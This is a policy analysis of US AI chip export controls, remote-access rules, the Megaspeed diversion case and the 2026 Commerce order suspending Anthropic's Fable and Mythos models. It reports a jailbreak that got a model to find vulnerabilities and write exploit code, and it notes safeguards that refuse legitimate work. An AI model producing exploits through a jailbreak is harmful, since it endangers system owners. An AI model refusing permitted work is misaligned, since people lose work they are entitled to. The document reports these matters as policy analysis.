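BIS mostly controls chips by performance rather than by name. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP.

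The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export a data-centre chip to China if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800. It also requires one for a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small chips. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips.

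Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits. The first controls, from October 2022, applied only to chips that could also exchange data with each other very quickly, so Nvidia sold China a version with slower connections. BIS dropped that condition in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the second tier began for a chip of its density.

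### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence, but it relented that summer. On December 8, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could also buy the much more powerful H200.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15. Exporters still need a licence, but the bureau now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both limits, but its newer Blackwell chips for data centres do not.

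According to the law firm Pillsbury, the licences require an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample of the chips, and they limit shipments of a product to China to half the amount shipped to American users. The testing could also raise money for the government, because chips made abroad have to enter the United States to be tested. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that these chips would presumably incur a 25% tariff.

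According to the Federal Register text, the buyer must also check its own customers so that barred organisations can't use the chips remotely. BIS would find this condition hard to enforce because it would depend largely on a company in China to report which other Chinese organisations were using its computers.

BIS has tightened the rules for Chinese companies outside China. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. But in May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this decision created an opening for Chinese companies' foreign branches.

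BIS closed the loophole on May 31, 2026, with guidance that the 2023 requirement still applied (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*). But the guidance didn't require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and nobody seems to know how many chips had been exported in the previous year.

### The remote-access gap

A Chinese developer that can't buy an H200 could instead rent one in Malaysia. It sends its data and programs over the internet to a data centre there, which runs the programs and returns the results. The chip never moves, so for years American export controls didn't cover the arrangement.

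BIS had created this gap itself. It advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That advice made more sense when customers mostly rented ordinary servers. Now that rented chips can train a leading AI model, their location matters much less.

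Renting chips also suits a spy agency because its front company can close the account and leave no hardware for an inspector to count, whereas a front company that buys thousands of chips has to explain where they went.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning it is already law but the bureau can still revise it. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

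Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to customers headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions.

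The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That works out to about 760 H200 chips, which would cost about $30 million at an assumed $40,000 each, very little by the standards of frontier AI. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between its buildings, because data centres linked to share work count as one.

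As its main check, the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This is the rule's most useful part for counterespionage, because a company that traces a customer's ownership to find a Chinese parent may also find an intelligence service's front company.

The rule also requires a data centre to get a licence if it starts using chips it already has to provide significant computing power to a Chinese company, even though the chips arrived legally. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That wording puts their supply of new chips at risk but leaves unclear whether continuing to serve the customer without a licence would be illegal.

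Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

At least two gaps remain. The remote-access requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data centre would need to know what its customer is computing to tell whether the requirement applies. The rule also depends on someone exporting a chip or transferring it abroad, so it probably doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

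*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote access rule the first policy response to the Nvidia affair. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this one. It is odd for an agency to say this about its own rule, and it suggests that the White House wanted someone other than the Commerce Department in charge.

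### Megaspeed

Megaspeed operated where the old rules were weakest. It is based in Singapore and ran data centres elsewhere in South-East Asia, and its former parent was 7Road, a Chinese games company. It has bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). That is about 160 times the cost of enough chips to reach the new rule's threshold.

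#### The alleged diversion

Investigators suspect that Megaspeed sent Nvidia's chips on to China, which the company denies. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers, and it has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

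Nvidia initially defended Megaspeed too. On October 29, 2026, Huang said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with general counsel Tim Teter's testimony that Megaspeed had refused to let Nvidia inspect its Malaysian sites. Nvidia may have gained access later, but neither man seems to have explained the difference.

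Even an accurate count could show only that the chips were still in Malaysia or Indonesia, not who was using them. If Megaspeed rented them to Chinese companies, it may not have broken any export rule before November 2026.

Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 doesn't seem to have cut off the company's supply of chips. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). A buyer on Nvidia's "no sell" list may still be able to get chips from the computer manufacturers that Nvidia supplies.

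Chips have also reached barred buyers by other routes. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) describes Chinese universities that obtained them despite American restrictions. In December the Justice Department charged a businessman named Shao with conspiring to evade export controls on $2.5 billion of servers. Megaspeed denied any connection to that case, according to Kommersant's *Megaspeed ответила на обвинения США по делу о поставках серверов Nvidia* (2026).

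#### Did the Commerce Department stop its investigation?

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, whom officials suspect of spying. Commerce has since stopped its investigation, but the Justice Department took over and is leading a criminal one.

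*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a less straightforward account from The New York Times. In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents on the case, saying that BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

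These events don't show that Teter got the investigation stopped. A lawyer is unlikely to want a case transferred to criminal prosecutors, and Kessler's reported reply was correct. But a supplier's lawyer shouldn't have been able to cite the head of the agency when he approached its investigators. Teter told the House committees that he had acted in Nvidia's interests and denied claims of intimidation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026).

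A source in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) alleged more broadly that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators turned to the FBI. The Justice Department cites 17 people charged in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under Trump. Both accounts could be true, because officials may have dropped other cases.

#### The letter from Warren and Coons

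On November 11, 2026, Warren and Coons, both Democrats, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and White House chief of staff Stephen Miller to preserve their records on Nvidia's chips and China. They wanted written confirmation by November 17 and a briefing for members of Congress.

Their list treats chip smuggling and espionage as one subject. It includes Teter's correspondence with Kessler, any assessment of the risk of letting Megaspeed buy chips, and any analysis of whether to give Nvidia a defensive briefing. That analysis could show whether anyone decided not to warn the company, and who.

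The senators complained that officials reportedly knew about the suspected operation but didn't block chip shipments to Megaspeed. Officials may have held back because putting Megaspeed on the Entity List would have shown its executives how seriously the government took the case, and might have ended the surveillance that was producing the intelligence. But that justification gets weaker with every shipment, and BIS agents had already interviewed the chief executive in person in June 2025.

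None of the three officials appears to have publicly confirmed that his office was preserving the records. In their joint statement, published on the day of the deadline, the Commerce and Justice departments defended the investigation and praised Lutnick but didn't mention preservation. A Commerce spokesperson had already said that the department acted "strictly by the book".

Other officials were less supportive of Commerce. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects their replies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had reportedly pushed to blacklist Megaspeed, said "Commerce has the pen". Trump defended Lutnick but said "he might have delayed it". Singapore's government said it had asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance".

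Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). BIS can list a company without a criminal conviction, so it could have acted while prosecutors were building their case.

### The four bills

The three House chairs who wrote to Huang want Congress to include four export-control bills in the annual defence authorization act. Congress passes that act almost every year, so a bill attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than one that needs its own Senate vote.

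| Bill | What it would do | How it could help against spies |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Make the administration notify Congress before it licenses advanced chips for China, and give lawmakers 30 days to object | Committees would see who the buyers are |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to verify where an exported chip is, and make exporters tell BIS about suspected diversion | Officials would hear about front companies sooner |
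| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls on chipmaking machines, and extend the US controls to their companies if they don't | China would find it harder to make its own chips for running a stolen model |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control the remote use of chips directly | Cloud providers would have to find out who their customers are |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act the same month. None of the four bills was law when the chairs made their appeal on November 12.

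The November rule does some of what the Remote Access Security Act would do, but only by regulating the export or transfer of chips. The bill would give BIS authority over remote access itself, which would help BIS if a company challenged the rule in court. The bill could also cover chips that have never left the United States.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to fixing what went wrong with Megaspeed. A legal duty to report suspected diversion might have made Nvidia tell the government when it stopped selling to Megaspeed, although Nvidia could have argued that a refused inspection wasn't evidence of smuggling.

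The AI OVERWATCH Act copies the process for reviewing large arms sales and shares its weakness, because both chambers would have to pass a resolution to block a licence and the president could veto it. The Act's main effect would probably be to make the administration justify its decisions to Congress.

### Do chip controls and security against theft need each other?

Export controls on chips and counterespionage support each other, but the controls depend more on security than the reverse. A shortage of chips hinders training a model much more than running one, so a country that steals a trained model avoids the step that the controls hinder most.

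If a foreign intelligence service stole a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, a server with eight H200s would have just enough memory to hold it, about 1.1 terabytes. Roughly 760 of these chips reach the November rule's threshold, and they would fill about 95 such servers. The service could stay below the threshold by renting slightly fewer chips and still run more than 90 copies at once.

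Someone who steals the model's weights doesn't have to train it, which is the step that chip controls make hardest. Training it on those 760 chips would take more than ten years if it required 10²⁶ operations, the point at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, and the chips ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. With 100,000 chips, it would take about a month.

The number of copies a thief can run limits how it can use a stolen model. Ninety copies, each working on many tasks at once, might be enough to find flaws in foreign software or analyse intercepted messages, but they would not be enough to serve millions of customers or run a vast number of AI researchers around the clock. Chip controls therefore do more to protect America's commercial and research lead after a theft than to prevent the uses that an intelligence service probably cares about most.

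Export controls also make the benefits of stealing a model shorter-lived. Once the stolen model is outdated, a country without enough chips to train a successor has to steal again, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to catch the thief.

#### Do controls encourage spying?

Chip controls make algorithmic secrets, which companies already struggle to protect, more valuable to China. A method that gets the same result from a third of the chips saves an American developer money, but it may be the only way for a Chinese developer with limited chips to keep up.

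The controls also create new targets for espionage. Someone who wants restricted chips would like to know which customers BIS suspects and what its next rule will prohibit, so the officials who write and enforce the rules are presumably targets. The New York Times reported that the Megaspeed executive may have been a Chinese agent trying to evade chip controls. If so, the controls help explain why a spy would cultivate the head of a chip company.

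Chip controls give China an extra incentive to spy on AI companies, but it would spy on them even without the controls. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, five months before the United States first restricted advanced AI chips. The extra incentive is a good reason to protect chip sellers and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) better, but it doesn't justify dropping the controls, because China would then have the chips as well as whatever its spies had already taken.

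### The industry's case against tighter controls

Nvidia mainly argues that export controls help its Chinese competitors. It says Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy Huawei's and write their software for those chips, and may not switch back even if the US relaxes the rules. Nvidia also loses revenue that it could spend on designing better chips.

This argument depends on how many good chips Huawei can make. If it can supply the whole Chinese market, American controls mostly shift sales from Nvidia to Huawei. If it can't, every chip Nvidia doesn't sell leaves China with less computing power. Controls on chipmaking machines limit Huawei's output, so the case for controlling chips is stronger if the MATCH Act or something like it works.

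Companies that own data centres complain that they have to work out who ultimately controls each customer, and that they may lose business to competitors that use non-US chips. Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of data centres that had served Chinese companies before November. The firm advises operators to comment on the threshold and on how BIS combines linked sites. These objections are fair, especially from companies that had relied on BIS's own advice since 2009.

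The industry can also argue that the government should enforce its existing rules before adding more. Smuggling is already illegal, and new paperwork mostly burdens companies that obey the law. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China in the year to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), yet the smuggling continued. More than half came from a single $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary. Large penalties deter established companies with reputations to protect much more than front companies, which can disappear.

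Nvidia objects to tracking chips on security grounds. In 2025 it argued that building kill switches and back doors into its products would help hackers and hostile governments. It is right about kill switches, since a spy who learned how to trigger one could shut down American data centres too.

A location check can be much simpler, though. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Beijing. The check doesn't require a way to switch the chip off, but it can't detect that someone in Beijing is renting the chip remotely.

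## Can export-control law reach an AI model and the staff who work on it?

Export-control law can probably reach a model's weights and the foreign staff who handle them. Whether it can reach people who only use the model over the internet is much less clear. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted as though it could, and Anthropic switched off its two newest models for all users worldwide.

### The deemed-export rule

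If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, export-control law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

Whether a release has occurred depends on what the person learns. Letting a foreign engineer inspect a design closely enough to understand it can be a release, and so can explaining it at a whiteboard. BIS said in 2016 that a brief look isn't necessarily a release and that merely being able to access something isn't one. An engineer who has permission to open a file but never opens it therefore hasn't received an export. A foreign intelligence service might still want to recruit that engineer, so a company can obey the rule and still give too many people access.

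A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, mainly refugees and people granted asylum. The regulations take those groups from an immigration law that bans hiring discrimination. The exemption makes sense because these people have a lasting right to live in the United States, whereas someone on a work visa may have to leave when the job ends. It would also be odd to treat sharing information with a refugee as exporting it to the government they fled.

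Suppose an American company needs a licence to send one of its chip designs to China. Three of its engineers were born in Shanghai and have parents there. One is now a US citizen, one is a permanent resident with a Chinese passport, and one is a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

| Engineer | Does the company need a licence to explain the design to them? | Would a count of "PRC nationals" include them? | Could Beijing put pressure on their parents? |
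|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No | Yes | Yes |
| Work-visa holder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rule covers one of the three engineers, and the headcount that Grassley and Banks requested in April would include two. But the senators' stated worry, that China puts pressure on people through their families, applies to all three. If the visa holder had become a Canadian citizen before moving to the United States, the rule would treat them as Canadian and the headcount would leave them out, even though their parents would face the same risk.

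The exemptions cover only what people learn inside the United States. If the US citizen emailed the design to a friend in Shanghai, that would be an ordinary export and would need a licence.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

The deemed-export rule matters only for technology that needs a licence, and for most of the history of AI no export-control list mentioned model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Developers of closed models don't publish the weights. Controlling published weights would achieve little, since anyone can download them.

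The rule also covered some weights produced abroad and set security conditions for data centres that held controlled weights. It warned American cloud providers that a foreign company could legally obtain weights by having its US subsidiary pay to train a model and then take the weights.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. A press release can't repeal a regulation, so the rule formally remained in place. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance.

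The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule to the White House budget office on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS did not formally end the AI Diffusion Rule until November 19, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. There, BIS stated that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster confirms that the entry for model weights has been removed.

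The new rule covers chips and computing power but doesn't replace the entry for model weights. General controls on dangerous uses and users still bar an American developer from knowingly supplying weights to a Chinese military-intelligence agency. But the developer probably doesn't need a licence to show the weights to an engineer on a work visa.

Losing the security conditions matters more for counterespionage than losing the licence requirement. Since someone stealing weights wouldn't apply for a licence, the more useful protection was the conditions, which would have set a binding federal standard for at least some of the places that store weights.

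### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend against cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

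On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It said Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions.

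The order's wording differed in two ways from the ban on access by foreign nationals that most accounts describe. It covered places as well as people, so an American working in London would have lost access. It also used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents, so a Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Texas would have kept access.

#### Why Anthropic shut out everyone

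Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. A billing address shows roughly where a customer is, but not whether the person typing has a green card. The problem was worse with business customers. The export lawyer Bombach pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* that the order could also reach their foreign employees and contractors. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company disabled both models for all users that night.

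#### Was the danger real?

An administration official told reporters that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

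Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the recall disproportionate in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested eight other models, including China's Kimi K2.7, all of which could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. If so, a Chinese hacker could have gotten that demonstration from a Chinese model without the jailbreak.

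Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that Fable's original and improved safeguards were both extraordinarily strong.

The government also had a concern closer to espionage. Officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). This is a better argument for restricting Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass, but it would justify requiring licences for particular partners, not for Anthropic's staff or Fable's users.

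### Did Commerce have the authority?

The June order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Nvidia received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A former government lawyer argued in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that the June letter was unprecedented in its breadth.

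Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military-intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But the regulation names specific countries, and the order also applied to Canadians and Britons.

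The harder question is what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- The **weights** fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff and others who handle them.
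- The model's **answers** might count if they contain information needed to develop or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. The letter didn't mention particular answers or say which controlled items they would help with.
- **Access** to the running model is what Commerce actually restricted, and it has the weakest basis. Treating access as an export contradicts BIS's own advice on remote computing, and the Remote Access Security Act would hardly be needed if BIS already had this power.

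Commerce could reply that access to a model differs from access to ordinary software because a customer can use it for distillation. *Harvard Law Review* answers this well by pointing out that programmers can also reconstruct something like a finished program's source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make access to a program a release, it is hard to see why it should make access to a model one.

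The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for covering the foreign employees who could open the weights than for covering the hundreds of millions of people who couldn't. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, sued on June 23 after losing access to Fable, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The suit might have settled the question, but the government lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling appears to be public.

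### How access returned, and on what terms

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, whom he had barred from the model two weeks earlier. In a letter, he said appropriate safeguards were in place but reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

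He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

The June 30 letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to show officials its threat reports before publishing them.

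In 18 days, Commerce obtained a promise from Anthropic to report malicious activity, which is close to what Grassley and Banks had asked companies about in April. It is unclear whether the promise covers a suspected theft of weights, because the detailed terms are secret. Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal.

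Other developers seem to have noticed the order against Anthropic. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request weakens the theory that officials were simply punishing Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. However, OpenAI never received a public order like Anthropic's.

An executive order of June 2 set up voluntary government reviews of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls as head of BIS, said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow that process, according to S&P Global (2026). His statement makes it hard to call the reviews voluntary.

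### What Congress asked

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on June 18, while both models were still off. Their 12 questions, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), focused on weak points in the order. The members asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had skipped the consultation that the 2018 statute requires. They requested answers by June 26.

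Kessler partly addressed this at the July hearing. He said the order rested on the government's own evaluation, "wasn't based on a phone call", and hadn't needed the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the Commerce Department's testing centre had done the technical assessment.

On August 3, five Democratic senators sent a broader letter to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The signatories were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly. In the letter, published by Schiff's office (2026), they accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable".

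The senators mainly argued that secrecy and surprise help China. A hospital or bank that can lose an American model overnight may choose a Chinese one that it can download and keep. The senators pointed out that the share price of a Chinese AI lab on the Entity List roughly doubled after the June order. They also noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model while investigating OpenAI's break-in, because American models refused to help.

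Neither example proves that customers switched because of the order. The share price reflects investors' expectations and may have risen for other reasons. Hugging Face's problem was over-cautious safeguards, not export controls, but the two are related because Anthropic got Fable back partly by adding a filter that refuses legitimate work more often.

The senators asked nine questions, including what standards the administration uses, which officials decide, how a company can contest a decision, and whether the government will use export controls again to restrict foreign nationals inside the United States. They also asked how the government would avoid cutting off foreign employees who pose no threat. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

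None of the recipients had responded when CyberScoop published *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, and no reply seems to have become public since. The senators are in the minority, so they can't force a reply.

### The order as a security measure

The order's great advantage was speed. Commerce shut down a model within hours of sending a letter, whereas senators who had written to nine companies in April were still waiting for a public answer. An export lawyer makes the best case for acting this quickly in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believe that foreigners can unlock a dangerous ability, it is cautious to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. If the ability is real, even a few days' delay could be harmful because nobody can undo a cyberattack.

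*The Fable Fiasco*, from the think tank R Street, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The objection holds for weights that somebody has already copied. But when a model runs only on its developer's servers, those servers are a very effective chokepoint, as the shutdown demonstrated.

A more serious problem is that the order was poorly targeted. Its legal basis was the risk from a few countries' military-intelligence agencies, but it also took the models away from American companies and from allies who were using Mythos to defend their networks. Even if Anthropic had been able to filter users by nationality, the order would have done little against a capable spy, who could use an American's account or a front company in Delaware. The order also did nothing to protect the weights from theft, since they stayed on the same servers behind the same defences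 throughout the 18 days.

The effect on foreign staff was worse, because some of them may have been the people best able to fix the jailbreak. Rozenshtein warns that lasting controls of this kind would make it very difficult for American developers to secure the foreign talent they depend on. Two weeks without access probably drove few people away by itself, but a researcher choosing between San Francisco and London now knows that the US government can lock her out of her own work in an evening, without suspecting her of anything. Such controls would not affect a Chinese-born permanent resident, even if Chinese intelligence were threatening his parents.

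Commerce could have acted almost as quickly and done much less damage. It could have exempted Anthropic's existing staff from the start instead of two weeks later, and limited the licence requirement to the countries named in its own regulation. An emergency letter could also expire after, say, 14 days unless officials published the evidence or gave it to Congress in private. For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish a control based on a model's technical abilities, so that every developer knows in advance what would trigger it. Without such a rule, only developers that have negotiated privately with the government know what it will tolerate. But the rule would take longer to write than a letter, and officials may not yet know how to measure the abilities that worry them.

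## Can the government ask about employees' nationality without causing discrimination or losing talent?

Members of Congress may ask a company how many Chinese nationals it employs, as Grassley and Banks did in April 2026, but the company has much less freedom to act on the answer. Turning away a Chinese-born engineer to keep the number down could break federal employment law, and so could some ways of determining the number. American AI companies also depend on Chinese-born researchers, who may leave if their employers treat them as suspects.

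### Why nationality might matter

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. David Shedd, a former acting director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress on June 25, 2026, that the duty applies "when called upon" (transcript in House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, 2026). Most Chinese citizens abroad may never be asked to cooperate.

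Chinese police can't arrest an engineer in San Francisco, so the law has little direct force there, but they can reach the engineer's parents. California Insider's *China Uses Fear and Coercion for Transnational Repression, Congressional Report Says* describes Anna Kwok, a pro-democracy activist in the United States whose father received an eight-month sentence in Hong Kong for a national-security offence. Kwok is a political opponent rather than an engineer with secrets to hand over, but engineers who read about her case have good reason to take a threat seriously.

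A company that knows which employees might face such threats can prepare them and offer help. Congress might also want to know if a developer has dozens of these employees in sensitive jobs and no plan for protecting them. Linwei Ding was a Chinese citizen, so a count of PRC nationals with access to Google's files would have included him. But his undisclosed second job and his uploads distinguished him from his innocent Chinese colleagues, which the count would not have done.

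### What nationality predicts

Suppose 1,000 people at a developer have access to model weights, and 100 of them are Chinese nationals. Suppose also that a Chinese intelligence service has a 1% chance each year of recruiting any given person among those 100, and a 0.1% chance of recruiting any given person among the other 900.

| Who keeps access | Expected recruits per year |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 1.9 |
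| Only the 900 who are not Chinese nationals | 0.9 |
| The 50 people whose jobs most need it, five of them Chinese nationals | about 0.1 |

Even with this tenfold difference in risk, 99 of the 100 Chinese nationals would do nothing wrong in an average year, and nearly half of the recruits would come from the rest of the staff. Excluding the Chinese nationals would halve the expected number of recruits, while cutting the list to 50 people without regard to nationality would reduce it by 95%.

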